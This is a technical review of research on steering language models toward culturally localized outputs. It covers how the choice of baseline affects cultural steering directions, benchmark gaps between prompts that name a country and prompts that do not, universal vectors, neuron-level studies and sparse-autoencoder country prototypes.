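*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* includes a worked example that allows a similar comparison. It describes three countries by their average scores on three internal features: (4.67, 0, 1.67) for Japan, (0, 4.33, 0) for the United States and (0, 0, 5.00) for the United Kingdom. The sentence "A warm cup of tea" scores (0, 0, 8). After subtracting the mean of the three countries from all four vectors, the sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.955 with the United Kingdom, −0.279 with Japan and −0.598 with the United States.

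Subtracting the American scores instead hardly changes the cosine with the United Kingdom, at 0.98, but raises the cosine with Japan to 0.54. The sentence and Japan both lack the American feature, and this shared absence now counts as a similarity. The United States no longer has a direction, because subtracting its scores from themselves leaves zero.

Said and Shock deliberately used a culturally loaded baseline. For each of Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, they wrote 200 pairs of English sentences, one about the country and the other a Western counterpart. They subtracted the Western average from each country's average and successfully steered Gemma 4 31B with the resulting directions. In one test, the prompt asked for the nickname of "this country's" football team without naming a country. An unsteered answer gave Australia's Socceroos, while the four directions correctly produced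 the Super Eagles, the Black Stars, the Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana.

The directions were less specific at a lower strength. At strength 30, the Ghana direction produced Nigerian content in 39.1% of responses and Ghanaian content in 38.6%. At strength 50, the Nigerian share fell to 15.0%. A shared component could cause this spill-over, because part of every direction means "less Western". However, that component should push towards Kenya and South Africa as much as towards Nigeria, and the largest mix-ups at strength 50 were between Ghana and Nigeria. Real overlap between the two West African countries may well explain more of the spill-over, or the model may produce Nigerian content whenever the topic is vaguely African. Said and Shock did not isolate the cause.

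No choice of baseline removes real overlap between cultures. In the example, C and D are similar cultures, and the cosine between their directions is 0.98 under the no-context baseline and 0.95 under the grand mean. Under either baseline, a text about C scores higher on D's direction than a text about D does. So a researcher who finds that a Ghanaian direction also responds to Nigerian texts cannot conclude from that alone that the baseline was bad.

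### What no baseline can change

The baseline cancels when one direction is subtracted from another:

$$(m_B - b) - (m_C - b) = m_B - m_C$$

In the example, this difference is (0, 4, 0) under every baseline, which is correct because B and C differ only on the second coordinate. The straight-line distance between the two means is also always 4. But cosines between directions depend on the baseline, so they are a poor way to judge how similar two cultures are in a model unless the researcher can defend the baseline.

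The baseline also need not affect comparisons between readings. If we subtract the dot product of an activation $h$ with C's direction from its dot product with B's direction, the baseline cancels and leaves $h \cdot (m_B - m_C)$. Scaling the directions to length one breaks this cancellation, because their original lengths depend on the baseline. A loaded baseline therefore does the most harm when a researcher looks at one culture's direction on its own, or puts all the directions on a common scale before comparing them.

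Changing the method doesn't avoid the problem. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations, in this case to predict which culture a text is about. A softmax probe gives each culture a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $a_c$, and calculates

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_c \cdot h + a_c}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot h + a_k}}$$

Using $w_B$ as a direction for B requires a baseline, because the data can determine only differences between cultures' weights, such as $w_B - w_C$. Adding any vector $u$ to every culture's weights multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, $e^{u \cdot h}$, so no prediction changes.

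Many training procedures fix the baseline by penalizing the squared size of the weights. This penalty is smallest when the weight vectors average to zero, so the probe describes each culture relative to the average of all the cultures, even if the researcher never thought about a baseline. Another option is to set one culture's weights to zero and measure the others relative to that culture. Social scientists call the first option effect coding and the second dummy coding.

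The difference $m_B - m_C$ doesn't depend on the baseline, but flaws in the prompts can still distort it. If the prompts about B are mostly about food and those about C are mostly about work, it will also capture the difference between food and work. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how such a flaw affects a direction. Their study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and skewed the data so that about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics.

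Subtracting the grand mean did not remove the planted topic. The resulting steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Deleting the topic direction by hand brought the score back to 0.583, so the topic caused the loss. Xenos and colleagues also tried their own method, which keeps the part of a direction along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 without topic labels.

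The marking cue can cancel out or stay in the direction, depending on whether all the cultures share it. If every culture's prompts begin "I live in", those words are in every culture mean, so subtracting the grand mean removes them. But only the Turkish prompts contain "Turkey", so any association the name has, including with the bird, stays in the Turkish direction under every baseline. The simple example doesn't show this difference because it gives the cue the same value for all four cultures.

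### Can steering results identify the right baseline?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that other vectors, pointing in different directions, would produce the same outputs. If so, a model's behaviour cannot show which direction is the real one, and researchers cannot settle the choice of baseline by trying several and keeping whichever steers best.

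Their proof starts from an approximation. For a small push, the scores $o$ that the model gives to each possible next token change in proportion to the push:

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

Here $o_0$ is the set of scores without steering, and $J$ (the Jacobian) is a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each score. Suppose a nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same result as steering with $v$. The same is true if we add any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

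The algebra is correct, but it assumes that such a $v_0$ exists. A model has many more possible next tokens than numbers in an activation, so the shape of $J$ does not guarantee that one exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that there are many because activations vary along relatively few directions, but they acknowledge that they have not verified the link. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so an undetectable $v_0$ would need to have no effect on any prompt. The proof also covers only pushes small enough for the approximation to hold.

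They also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference to how strongly classifiers detected the trait, averaging 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In another test, they extracted two vectors for each trait by different methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, but had similar effects. In the −0.54 case, the effects may also have been similar because neither vector did very much.

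The raw next-token scores look less equivalent. Perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector changed these scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so they affected the output in ways that the trait classifiers didn't measure. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the proof does, namely that quite different vectors can score alike on one trait while changing other things about the text.

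That weaker claim matters for culture because two baselines might give Turkish directions that do equally well on a quiz about Turkey, while one of the directions also makes the model less American in ways the quiz doesn't cover. Extra assumptions might narrow the range of possible directions. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, mentions statistical independence and sparsity. The later version leaves open whether such constraints would recover a unique direction.

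Switching from a no-context baseline to the grand mean changes every direction by the same vector, which is the gap between the default and the average culture. By the proof, this would be harmless only if that vector had no effect on the output. In Arif and colleagues' three models, naming a country both moved the activation and changed the advice, so the gap probably does affect the output, and the choice of baseline is then not an example of the ambiguity in the proof.

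A loaded baseline can also produce good steering results. In the invented example, a model answering a no-context prompt starts at $b$, and adding B's direction once gives $b + (m_B - b) = m_B$. Steering from $b$ therefore reaches the mean for B exactly, even though B's direction has a cosine of 0.65 with the direction for a culture that is B's opposite on the second coordinate.

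## What happened when researchers subtracted a prompt with no cultural context?

Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted no-context prompts to get directions for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. All five directions made Gemma2-9b-it's answers more local. The American direction worked about as well as the others, though it should have done very little if the no-context prompt were simply an American prompt without the label.

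### The same question with and without a country

The benchmark has 11,974 items, and most offer one answer from the country in question and one from the United States. For the items about the United States, the American answer counts as the local one. There are four tasks:

- Names: which name is most likely to be the user's, for example Sergey or Bill.
- Cities: where the user most likely lives, for example Istanbul or Chicago.
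- Customs: questions that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about food, drink, traditions and laws, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here".
- CulturalBench: questions from an existing test of cultural knowledge, after GPT-4o had removed the names of countries.

Each question was either in English or in the country's language, and it either began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" or named no country. Prompts with the statement are explicit. Prompts in which only the language hints at the country are implicit. The explicit-implicit gap is the difference in how often a model picks the local answer:

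$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}(\text{English, with "I live in X"}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{translated, no country})$$

For the United States there is nothing to translate, so the gap compares English prompts with and without the statement.

The gap averaged 35 percentage points for Gemma2-9b-it and 22 for the larger Gemma2-27b-it. It was 37 points for Llama-3.1-8b-it and 20 for Llama-3.1-70b-it. The other three models were GPT-4o, the base version of Llama-3.1-8b and Aya Expanse 8B. Aya, a model built for many languages, had the largest single gap, at 68 points for Bengali. So the models could often give the local answer, but did not when the language was the only clue.

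Refusals affect some of these figures. Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Gemma2-9b-it left fewer than 1% of the questions unanswered in each task, so its results are easier to interpret.

Cues other than a country's name can also mark a prompt's cultural context. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question, Gemma2-9b-it's gap for Turkey fell from 38 points to 21. With French words, its gap for France fell from 34 to 9. Adding a statement such as "I am currently speaking Turkish" raised the model's average accuracy from 60.4% to 83.8%, close to the 88.1% it reached when the prompt named a country. If the question is already in Turkish, that statement adds no information, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the user's background. Llama-3.1-8b-it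 gained much less, rising from 55.5% to 64.5%, compared with 89.8% when the prompt named the country.

### Which layers use the country

To find out where the country enters the computation, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They first ran a source prompt, such as a Turkish question that begins "I live in Turkey" and labels its options A and B. They then ran the same question without that statement and with the options labeled 1 and 2, replacing the last token's activation at one layer with the one from the first run.

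The labels show what the patch transferred. If the model answers with a letter, the patch transferred the finished answer from the source prompt. If it answers with the number of the Turkish option, the patch transferred the country, and the model determined the label from the second prompt.

When the researchers patched early layers, the answer didn't change because later layers overwrote the new information. Patching very late layers made the model give the source prompt's letter. When they patched the layers in between, the probability of the Turkish option's number rose sharply at about layer 23 of 42 and dropped at about layer 30.

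They also patched from translated questions into English ones, with no country named in either. The probability rose and fell at the same layers but peaked lower. The language of the question therefore seems to influence the answer at the same stage as naming a country does, but more weakly.

### How they built the vectors

To compute the vectors, Veselovsky and colleagues asked the model to write out its chosen option in full, ended each prompt with "My guess is", and recorded the activation at the last token.

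The researchers used only questions where the model chose the local answer when the prompt stated a cultural context and the other answer when it didn't. The culture mean averages over the prompts with the statement, and the baseline averages over the same questions without it. Using the same questions for both is a strength because topics such as food or names cancel out in the subtraction.

However, the selection gives each country a separate baseline. For Turkey, the baseline consists mostly of prompts that the model was about to answer with the American option. For the United States, it consists of prompts that the model was about to answer with a non-American option, so it is biased away from the American option by design. The identity with a single baseline $b$ therefore holds only roughly here.

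Each vector also has two versions, one from English questions and one from translated questions. In the translated version, both averages for Turkey come from Turkish prompts, so subtracting one from the other also cancels the language. The language-only vectors, made by subtracting English prompts from their translations, improved accuracy by only about 7 points on average.

### Steering by country and task

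Veselovsky and colleagues added each vector at a single layer and only to newly generated tokens. They tried strengths from −2 to 2 at layers 15 to 30, and the vectors increased local answers from about layer 19 to layer 28. The table gives the percentage of local answers from Gemma2-9b-it, using the translated version of each vector:

| Country | No context | Steered | "I live in X" |
|---|---|---|---|
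| Bangladesh | 62.8 | 78.9 | 89.4 |
| France | 54.7 | 64.8 | 88.4 |
| Russia | 53.2 | 75.5 | 87.7 |
| Turkey | 55.9 | 70.4 | 91.9 |
| United States | 52.4 | 69.5 | 88.3 |

Steering never did as well as naming the country. It closed 65% of the gap for Russia but only 30% for France. The English vectors also worked on prompts in other languages, so the directions do not depend on the language they came from.

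The results by task include a useful check, a vector made only from the name questions:

| Task | No context | Steered | Steered, names vector | "I live in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 55.2 | 68.0 | 77.1 | 91.4 |
| Cities | 46.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| Customs | 48.4 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 84.4 |
| CulturalBench | 74.2 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 88.2 |

The names vector improved results on all four tasks and did better than the vector from all the tasks combined. Facts about first names alone could not have helped with cities or drinks, so the vector must include something more general, which could be the country, the idea of being non-American, or a tendency to take the user's background into account.

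Small differences in these tables should not carry much weight. Veselovsky and colleagues picked the layer and strength that scored best for each country, which tends to exaggerate the gains. Some figures also changed between versions of the paper. The vector from English questions brought the cities task to 68.5% in the 2025 preprint and 87.3% in the published version.

Subtracting a vector instead of adding it made answers less local and more American. We would expect this if the directions for the other countries partly mean "less American", but also from almost any push away from the local answer, because most questions about those countries had only two options, one of them American.

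Steering at strength 2 also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.5 to 4.2 points from 68.8%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 7.8 to 11.4 points from 65.1%. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering may disturb the model's American default, since the losses were largest in categories such as superstitions and misinformation. The American vector caused the smallest loss on TruthfulQA, but that loss was still 7.8 points, so much of the damage probably comes from steering of any kind.

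### Stories, recipes and stereotypes

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested whether steering changes how a model writes, which multiple-choice questions cannot show. They gave the models 24 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, and generated 30 responses to each. They then turned the responses into vectors and averaged the cosine similarity between them, so a higher score means less variety.

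Naming the country made responses less varied, and steering mostly avoided this. For Turkish, Gemma2-9b-it's similarity score, which is higher when responses are less varied, was 0.396 with no country named, 0.434 with the country named and 0.411 with steering. For Bengali, the steered responses were slightly more varied than the unsteered ones.

GPT-4o also compared pairs of responses for stereotyping and faithfulness to the culture. It rated steered responses as less stereotyped than explicitly prompted ones in every language except French, and as more faithful in every language except Turkish. Several of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The values GPT-4o expresses by default are also close to northern Europe's, so it isn't an ideal judge of faithfulness to Bangladeshi culture. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with people from the cultures involved.

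Individual examples suggest that the vectors can be imprecise. With the Turkish vector, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which the model described as Levantine, and a request for a local dish produced a Syrian dip. The Bangladeshi vector produced bharatanatyam, a classical dance from southern India. The French vector correctly produced French answers, the cancan and cassoulet. These are only single responses, but they are what we might expect if the vectors specify a broad region, or "not American", better than they specify a country.

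### Naming the United States also helped

Without a country in the prompt, Gemma2-9b-it chose the American answer to questions about the United States only 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding "I live in the United States" raised this to 88.3%. The preprint reports a similar rise, from 59.9% to 89.5%. All seven models gained between 16 and 43 points.

An English prompt with no cultural context is therefore not equivalent to an American one. If it were, adding a statement that names the United States would hardly have changed the answers. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that this is because English is so widely used that an English prompt could come from almost anywhere, and naming the United States narrows the possibilities.

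The model's writing gives the same impression. When asked for a local dish with no country named, Gemma2-9b-it gave a recipe for ribollita, a Tuscan soup. With the American vector, it gave one for Texas chili. In an example from the preprint by Veselovsky and colleagues, the model invented "Global Story Sharing Day" when asked for a new holiday, but with the American vector it invented "National Gratitude Day", with potlucks and barbecues. Naming the United States also raised the stereotype score for English stories from 0.008 to 0.403, the largest increase for any country.

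The model may still have an American default despite this result. The name and city questions test only what the model guesses about the user, and a model can be unsure where a user lives but still assume American customs when it gives advice or describes a scene. A default can also be closer to America than to anywhere else without being especially American, as with the image prompts whose results still changed somewhat when researchers added "in the United States".

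Unlike the home culture's direction in the invented example, the real American direction evidently contains more than the marking cue, since it raised American answers by 17.1 points, compared with 14.5 for the Turkish direction on Turkish questions and 10.1 for the French direction on French ones. Two likely reasons are that the no-context prompt contains only part of the model's American content and that the selection of questions moved the American baseline further from America. Recomputing the vectors from all the no-context prompts, regardless of how the model answered, would separate these explanations, and comparing the vectors' lengths would show how much shorter the American one becomes.

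### A vector averaged over the other countries

Veselovsky and colleagues also tested whether the five directions share a useful part. For each country, they averaged the vectors of the other four into what they call a universal vector, then used it to steer answers about the country left out.

Some algebra shows why this is a good test. Write $d_k$ for the vector of country $k$ and $\bar d$ for the average of all five vectors. The universal vector for country $k$ is then

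$$u_k = \frac{5\bar d - d_k}{4} = \bar d - \frac{1}{4}\,(d_k - \bar d)$$

This vector contains the part common to all five vectors and a small push away from whatever distinguishes country $k$. If it makes answers about Turkey more Turkish, the improvement can't come from the distinctively Turkish part of Turkey's vector. With a single baseline, $\bar d$ would be exactly the shared component.

The universal vector raised accuracy over the no-context prompt for every country, from 62.8% to 69.2% for Bangladesh, from 54.7% to 58.6% for France, from 53.2% to 69.0% for Russia and from 55.9% to 68.0% for Turkey. The gain for Turkey was 83% of the gain from the country's own vector, so much of the Turkish vector's effect on these questions isn't specific to Turkey.

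For the United States, subtracting the universal vector at strength −2 worked best, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%. This fits a loaded baseline well, because if the average of the Bangladeshi, French, Russian and Turkish vectors means "less American", subtracting it should make answers more American. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the vector "may simply learn to provide the 'non-American' answer".

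### The test with five options

To check this, Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with five options per question, one from each country. A vector that only means "non-American" would still leave four options to choose from. The table gives the percentage of local answers, and guessing would score 20%:

| Country | No context | Universal vector | Own vector | "I live in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
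| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

The universal vector again helped for every country. For the first four countries, this result doesn't fully rule out the "non-American" explanation. The vector could have raised Russian answers from 28.6% to 56.5% just by removing American answers, without changing the balance among the other four options, if the model had previously chosen the American option about 49% of the time. For Bangladesh, about 22% would have been enough.

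The result for the United States is harder to explain this way. The best setting there added the universal vector, and American answers rose from 21.9% to 37.1%. If the vector meant only "non-American", adding it would have reduced them.

The shared part may instead make the model rely more on any clues about the user's background. Russian text points to Russia and English text points, more loosely, to the United States, so the same vector could produce different local answers in each language. If so, a marking cue such as "I live in" may switch on a process that the model can also use when the only clue is the language.

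The sign may also have changed between the two tests because the vectors were different. If Veselovsky and colleagues extracted new vectors from the five-option questions, the baseline prompts would include wrong answers from several countries instead of mostly American ones, so the new vectors would carry less of the "non-American" meaning. The shared part would still need to do something useful to raise American answers, but its content could differ between the tests.

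The importance of the shared part also varies by country. For Russia, the universal vector did slightly better than the Russian one at the same layer and strength. For Bangladesh and the United States, the country's own vector did much better, so those directions clearly contain country-specific content too. Veselovsky and colleagues call their evidence for a universal mechanism preliminary, which seems right given only five countries and one model.

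### Do models have neurons for culture in general?

If models have a general mechanism for culture, it might be visible in their neurons. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that computes one number for each token, and this number affects what the layer adds to the residual stream. Two studies looked for neurons that serve many cultures and reached opposite conclusions.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found no neurons common to all six of the cultures they compared. They used text associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and four models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero on each culture's text. They then rescaled the six frequencies to sum to 1 and calculated their entropy:

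$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{6} p_m \log p_m$$

Here $p_m$ is culture $m$'s share of the total. The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active for only one culture and about 1.79, the maximum, if it is equally active for all six. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then removed those specific to a language.

This method is designed to find specialised neurons. A neuron that is equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy, so it won't be among the lowest 1%. The absence of shared neurons therefore largely follows from the selection rule and is weak evidence against a general mechanism. The study provides better evidence that specialised neurons exist, because switching off the neurons for one culture made the models worse at predicting that culture's text and had little effect on text from other cultures.

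Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, did find culture-general neurons. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer:

$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial n}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. The score approximates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

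A neuron can score highly just because it helps with multiple-choice questions. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore subtracted each neuron's score on a control set that kept the answer options but removed the questions. They also excluded the neurons that mattered most in a reading exercise where the answer was always a country mentioned in the passage, to filter out neurons that only respond to country names. This problem is similar to that of the marking cue.

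They then switched off the remaining top-scoring neurons, which made up less than 1% of the total. In gemma-3-12b-it, accuracy on questions from new topics fell from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 63.6%. Scores on two tests of general language understanding changed by less than 3 points. The effect was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where accuracy on a test of common sense also fell, from 76.7% to 52.0%.

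The disagreement is partly about what to subtract. Namazifard and Galke compare cultures with each other, which removes anything common to all of them. Yamamoto and colleagues keep those common features because they compare cultural questions with a control that has no cultural question. A model could easily contain both neurons specific to one culture and neurons that respond to culture in general.

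The results also conflict directly. Yamamoto and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce Namazifard and Galke's method on gemma-3-12b-it, and the neurons it selected had almost no effect on their test scores. Namazifard and Galke had measured how well models predict text, which depends on every word, while the later study measured correct answers. Neurons that respond to characteristic words could matter for predicting text but have almost no effect on answering questions correctly.

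Even the culture-general neurons do not seem to control whether a model answers locally. The highest-scoring one in gemma-3-12b-it contributed positively on only 29% of the questions, and those were spread over many topics and countries. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold pieces of cultural knowledge and do not signal that culture is relevant. Their questions also named the country, so they tested what a model knows about a given country, whereas the universal vector improved answers when the prompt named no country. A general mechanism could still exist as a direction spread over many neurons, each with a small effect, and neither method would be likely to find it.

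## Does subtracting the mean across cultures remove the bias?

Subtracting the grand mean removes the shared component completely. The directions also no longer depend on how a model answers a prompt that names no country. But a bias towards English-speaking countries can still enter through which cultures are averaged and which texts represent each culture.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Simran Khanuja and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the grand mean to find out which countries a model's default answers resemble, and a close variant of it for steering. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Veselovsky and colleagues extracted directions from the same Gemma-2-9B chat model with no-context prompts.

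### Country profiles made of features

The data are 4,334 one-sentence assertions about 22 countries. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues sampled 100 from CANDLE, a collection of statements that a program extracted from web pages. GPT-4.1 wrote about 100 more for each, and Gemini-2.5-Pro checked them.

They then converted the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts:

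$$h \approx b_0 + \sum_j z_j w_j$$

Here $b_0$ is a constant, $w_j$ is a fixed direction for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features per layer in the main Gemma-2-9B experiments, but its training keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero for any one token. As a result, each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B responds to olives and olive oil, and is more active than average for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

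For each assertion, Khanuja and colleagues recorded the highest value that each feature reached at any token. They ranked the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation $A_j$ reveals about the country $C$:

$$I(A_j; C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c) \log \frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

A breakfast feature that is equally active for every country scores zero. They kept the top features until these accounted for 10% of the total, then averaged them over each country's assertions. The result, which they call a prototype, is a culture mean computed from features instead of raw activations. Choosing features this way already does part of what subtracting a baseline would do, because it removes whatever all the countries share equally. It keeps features that many countries share unequally, such as one for tea that is active for 18 of the 22.

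The assertions from GPT-4.1 also help with the marking cue. Every CANDLE assertion contains a country's name or a variant of it, and the name stays in that country's direction under any baseline. Khanuja and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to use names of countries, nationalities or cities. In Gemma-2-2B, 14.11% of the selected features came from the first layer when they used CANDLE alone, and 0.17% when they added the GPT-4.1 assertions. Features in the earliest layers mostly detect particular words, so the prototypes depend less on the names.

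### Two baselines, one direction

To diagnose the default, Khanuja and colleagues subtract the grand mean of the 22 prototypes. To steer towards a country, they subtract the mean of the other 21. These look like different baselines, but they give parallel directions. With $k$ cultures counted equally, the mean of the others is $(kg - m_c)/(k-1)$, so

$$m_c - \frac{kg - m_c}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(m_c - g)$$

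The steering direction is longer by a factor of $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of cultures. This factor is 1.05 for the 22 countries here and would be 2 in a study of two cultures. The extra length hardly matters here, because the steering strength was chosen separately for each country from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

The result also holds for unequal weights, as long as the other cultures keep their relative weights when culture $c$ is left out. The factor is then $1/(1-w_c)$, where $w_c$ is the culture's share of the average. If a culture has a third of the weight, subtracting the mean of the others gives a direction 1.5 times as long as subtracting the grand mean.

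Directions measured from the grand mean sum to zero when all cultures count equally, which limits how similar they can look. If they all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine must be $-1/(k-1)$ for $k$ cultures, or −0.05 for 22 cultures and −0.25 for five. Low cosines between these directions are therefore no evidence that the model represents the cultures as distinct.

### The default as seen from the grand mean

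A no-context baseline makes the model's default the zero point, so a researcher can't measure where that default lies. Subtracting the grand mean instead makes this possible. Khanuja and colleagues gave the models open-ended prompts from Veselovsky and colleagues that named no country. They extracted the features of each response, subtracted the grand mean, and found the country whose centred prototype had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

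For Gemma-2-9B, the closest country was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%, compared with about 4.5% per country under an even split. Egypt, South Korea and Turkey were among the countries that were rarely closest. This suggests that the model itself has an Anglo-American default, with evidence from its internal features as well as its wording.

The 60% may be too high, however, because the method assigns every response to a country, even when the response has no cultural content. In the paper's three-country example, the features stand for rice, baseball and tea, and a sentence that activates none of them scores (0, 0, 0). After the mean is subtracted, this sentence has a cosine of 0.26 with the United States, −0.14 with Japan and −0.16 with the United Kingdom. The method therefore classifies it as American, because the American prototype overlaps least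 with the average.

The same could happen in Gemma if assertions about the United States activate the selected features only weakly. One default response was a review of a headband that turns brainwaves into music. Its only apparent sign of being American is the absence of any other culture. Several of the prompts, such as explaining photosynthesis to a five-year-old, are also unlikely to elicit any mention of a culture.

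Khanuja and colleagues summarise the skew with a concentration index, which is 0 when all 22 countries have equal shares and rises as a few dominate. For Gemma-2-9B, the index was 0.333 with no country in the prompt. It fell to 0.115 when they added "I am from" and a country to the prompt and pooled the responses for all the countries, but 19.8% of responses were still closest to the United States and 15.5% to the United Kingdom. With steering, the index was 0.051 when the prompt named the country and 0.045 when it didn't.

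Part of the improvement from steering is circular, because steering adds a country's centred prototype to the model and the index then counts how many responses resemble that same prototype. Even so, in the most balanced condition the United States had 13.1% of the responses and the United Kingdom 10.7%, both more than twice an even share. Subtracting the grand mean removes the default from the directions but not from the model being steered.

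### Steering compared with naming the country

In a less circular test, two language models judged the responses in pairs. One response in each pair came from a steered model whose prompt named no country, and the other came from an unsteered model whose prompt named the country. If the judges disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie.

For Gemma-2-9B, steering won 48% of the comparisons on cultural faithfulness, lost 24% and tied 28%. On rarity, meaning how uncommon the cultural details were, it won 53% and lost 17%. Against naming the country alone, steering combined with naming won 55% of the comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering alone won 37% of the rarity comparisons and lost 29%.

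Veselovsky and colleagues had found the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where steering the same model never did as well as naming the country. The difference can't be credited to the grand mean, because Khanuja and colleagues also steered at every layer instead of one, used features instead of raw activations, and asked for free writing instead of a choice between fixed options. For each country, they also picked the lowest strength at which steering outscored the explicit prompt and the text was still reasonably fluent. If they chose these strengths on the same prompts they used for the comparison, the win rates overstate the benefit.

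The results vary a lot by country. These are the faithfulness comparisons for Gemma-2-9B, 25 for each country:

| Country | Steering won | Tied | Naming the country won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Mexico | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| India | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| England | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| United States | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Canada | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Russia | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Israel | 5 | 10 | 10 |
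| Egypt | 5 | 9 | 11 |

The United States had many ties, including 14 of its 25 comparisons on rarity. Khanuja and colleagues attribute this to the default, since a model that already writes American stories has little room to become more American. This limit applies however specific the American direction is, because it comes from where the model starts. Australia doesn't fit the pattern, since it is also English-speaking but had the second-best result in the table.

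### Why did Egypt and Israel do worse?

For Egypt and Israel, steering alone lost to naming the country. Combining the two reversed this, with 13 wins and 5 losses for Egypt and 9 and 6 for Israel. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that these vectors contain relevant knowledge but don't identify the country without a cue in the prompt. They don't establish why.

The features may explain this. In the later layers, the feature they list as most characteristic of Egypt responds to Islam and is also on their list for Turkey. An early-layer feature for Arabic and Islamic culture appears for both countries too. Subtracting the grand mean brings out whatever separates a country from the rest of the set, and Egypt is the only Arab country in the set. A direction for "Muslim and Middle Eastern" separates Egypt from nearly all the others, so the method can produce a direction that doesn't separate Egypt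 from Jordan or Morocco.

*YaPO* (2026) describes a related problem, in which ordinary steering vectors mix several factors and so struggle to distinguish similar cultures, such as those in the Middle East. It proposes learning the vector from examples of preferred answers, using sparse autoencoder features. The Egyptian result suggests that switching to these features isn't enough by itself.

Being the only country from its region on the list can't be the whole explanation, because Thailand is the only Southeast Asian country and Mexico the only Latin American one, and both did well. The model or the judges may know Thai and Mexican details that are easier to recognise. There are signs of the same regional blurring elsewhere, though. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share a feature for places in China, and steering towards Japan also made responses more similar to the South Korean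 and Chinese prototypes.

### Who is in the average?

Seven of the 22 labels name English-speaking countries: Australia, Canada, England, Ireland, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain bring the Western total to 12. Egypt is the only African country, and there are no South American countries.

A culture that appears several times in the list pulls the grand mean towards itself. In the four-culture example, counting the home culture A three times moves the content part of the grand mean from (0, 0) to (1, 0.33), a third of the way to A. The cosine between B and C rises from −0.60 to 0.01. As A's weight grows further, it approaches 0.63, the value for a baseline with exactly A's content. So a grand mean can be culturally loaded too, to a degree that depends on the list.

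The list of labels also affects which features are selected. Features that help tell the labels apart have higher mutual information, and because England, Scotland, Ireland and the United Kingdom are all on the list, features that distinguish among them can be selected. The concentration index also depends on the list. Even with a perfect score of 0, 32% of default responses would go to the English-speaking labels, including 14% to the United Kingdom, England and Scotland, while the whole of Africa would get 4.5%.

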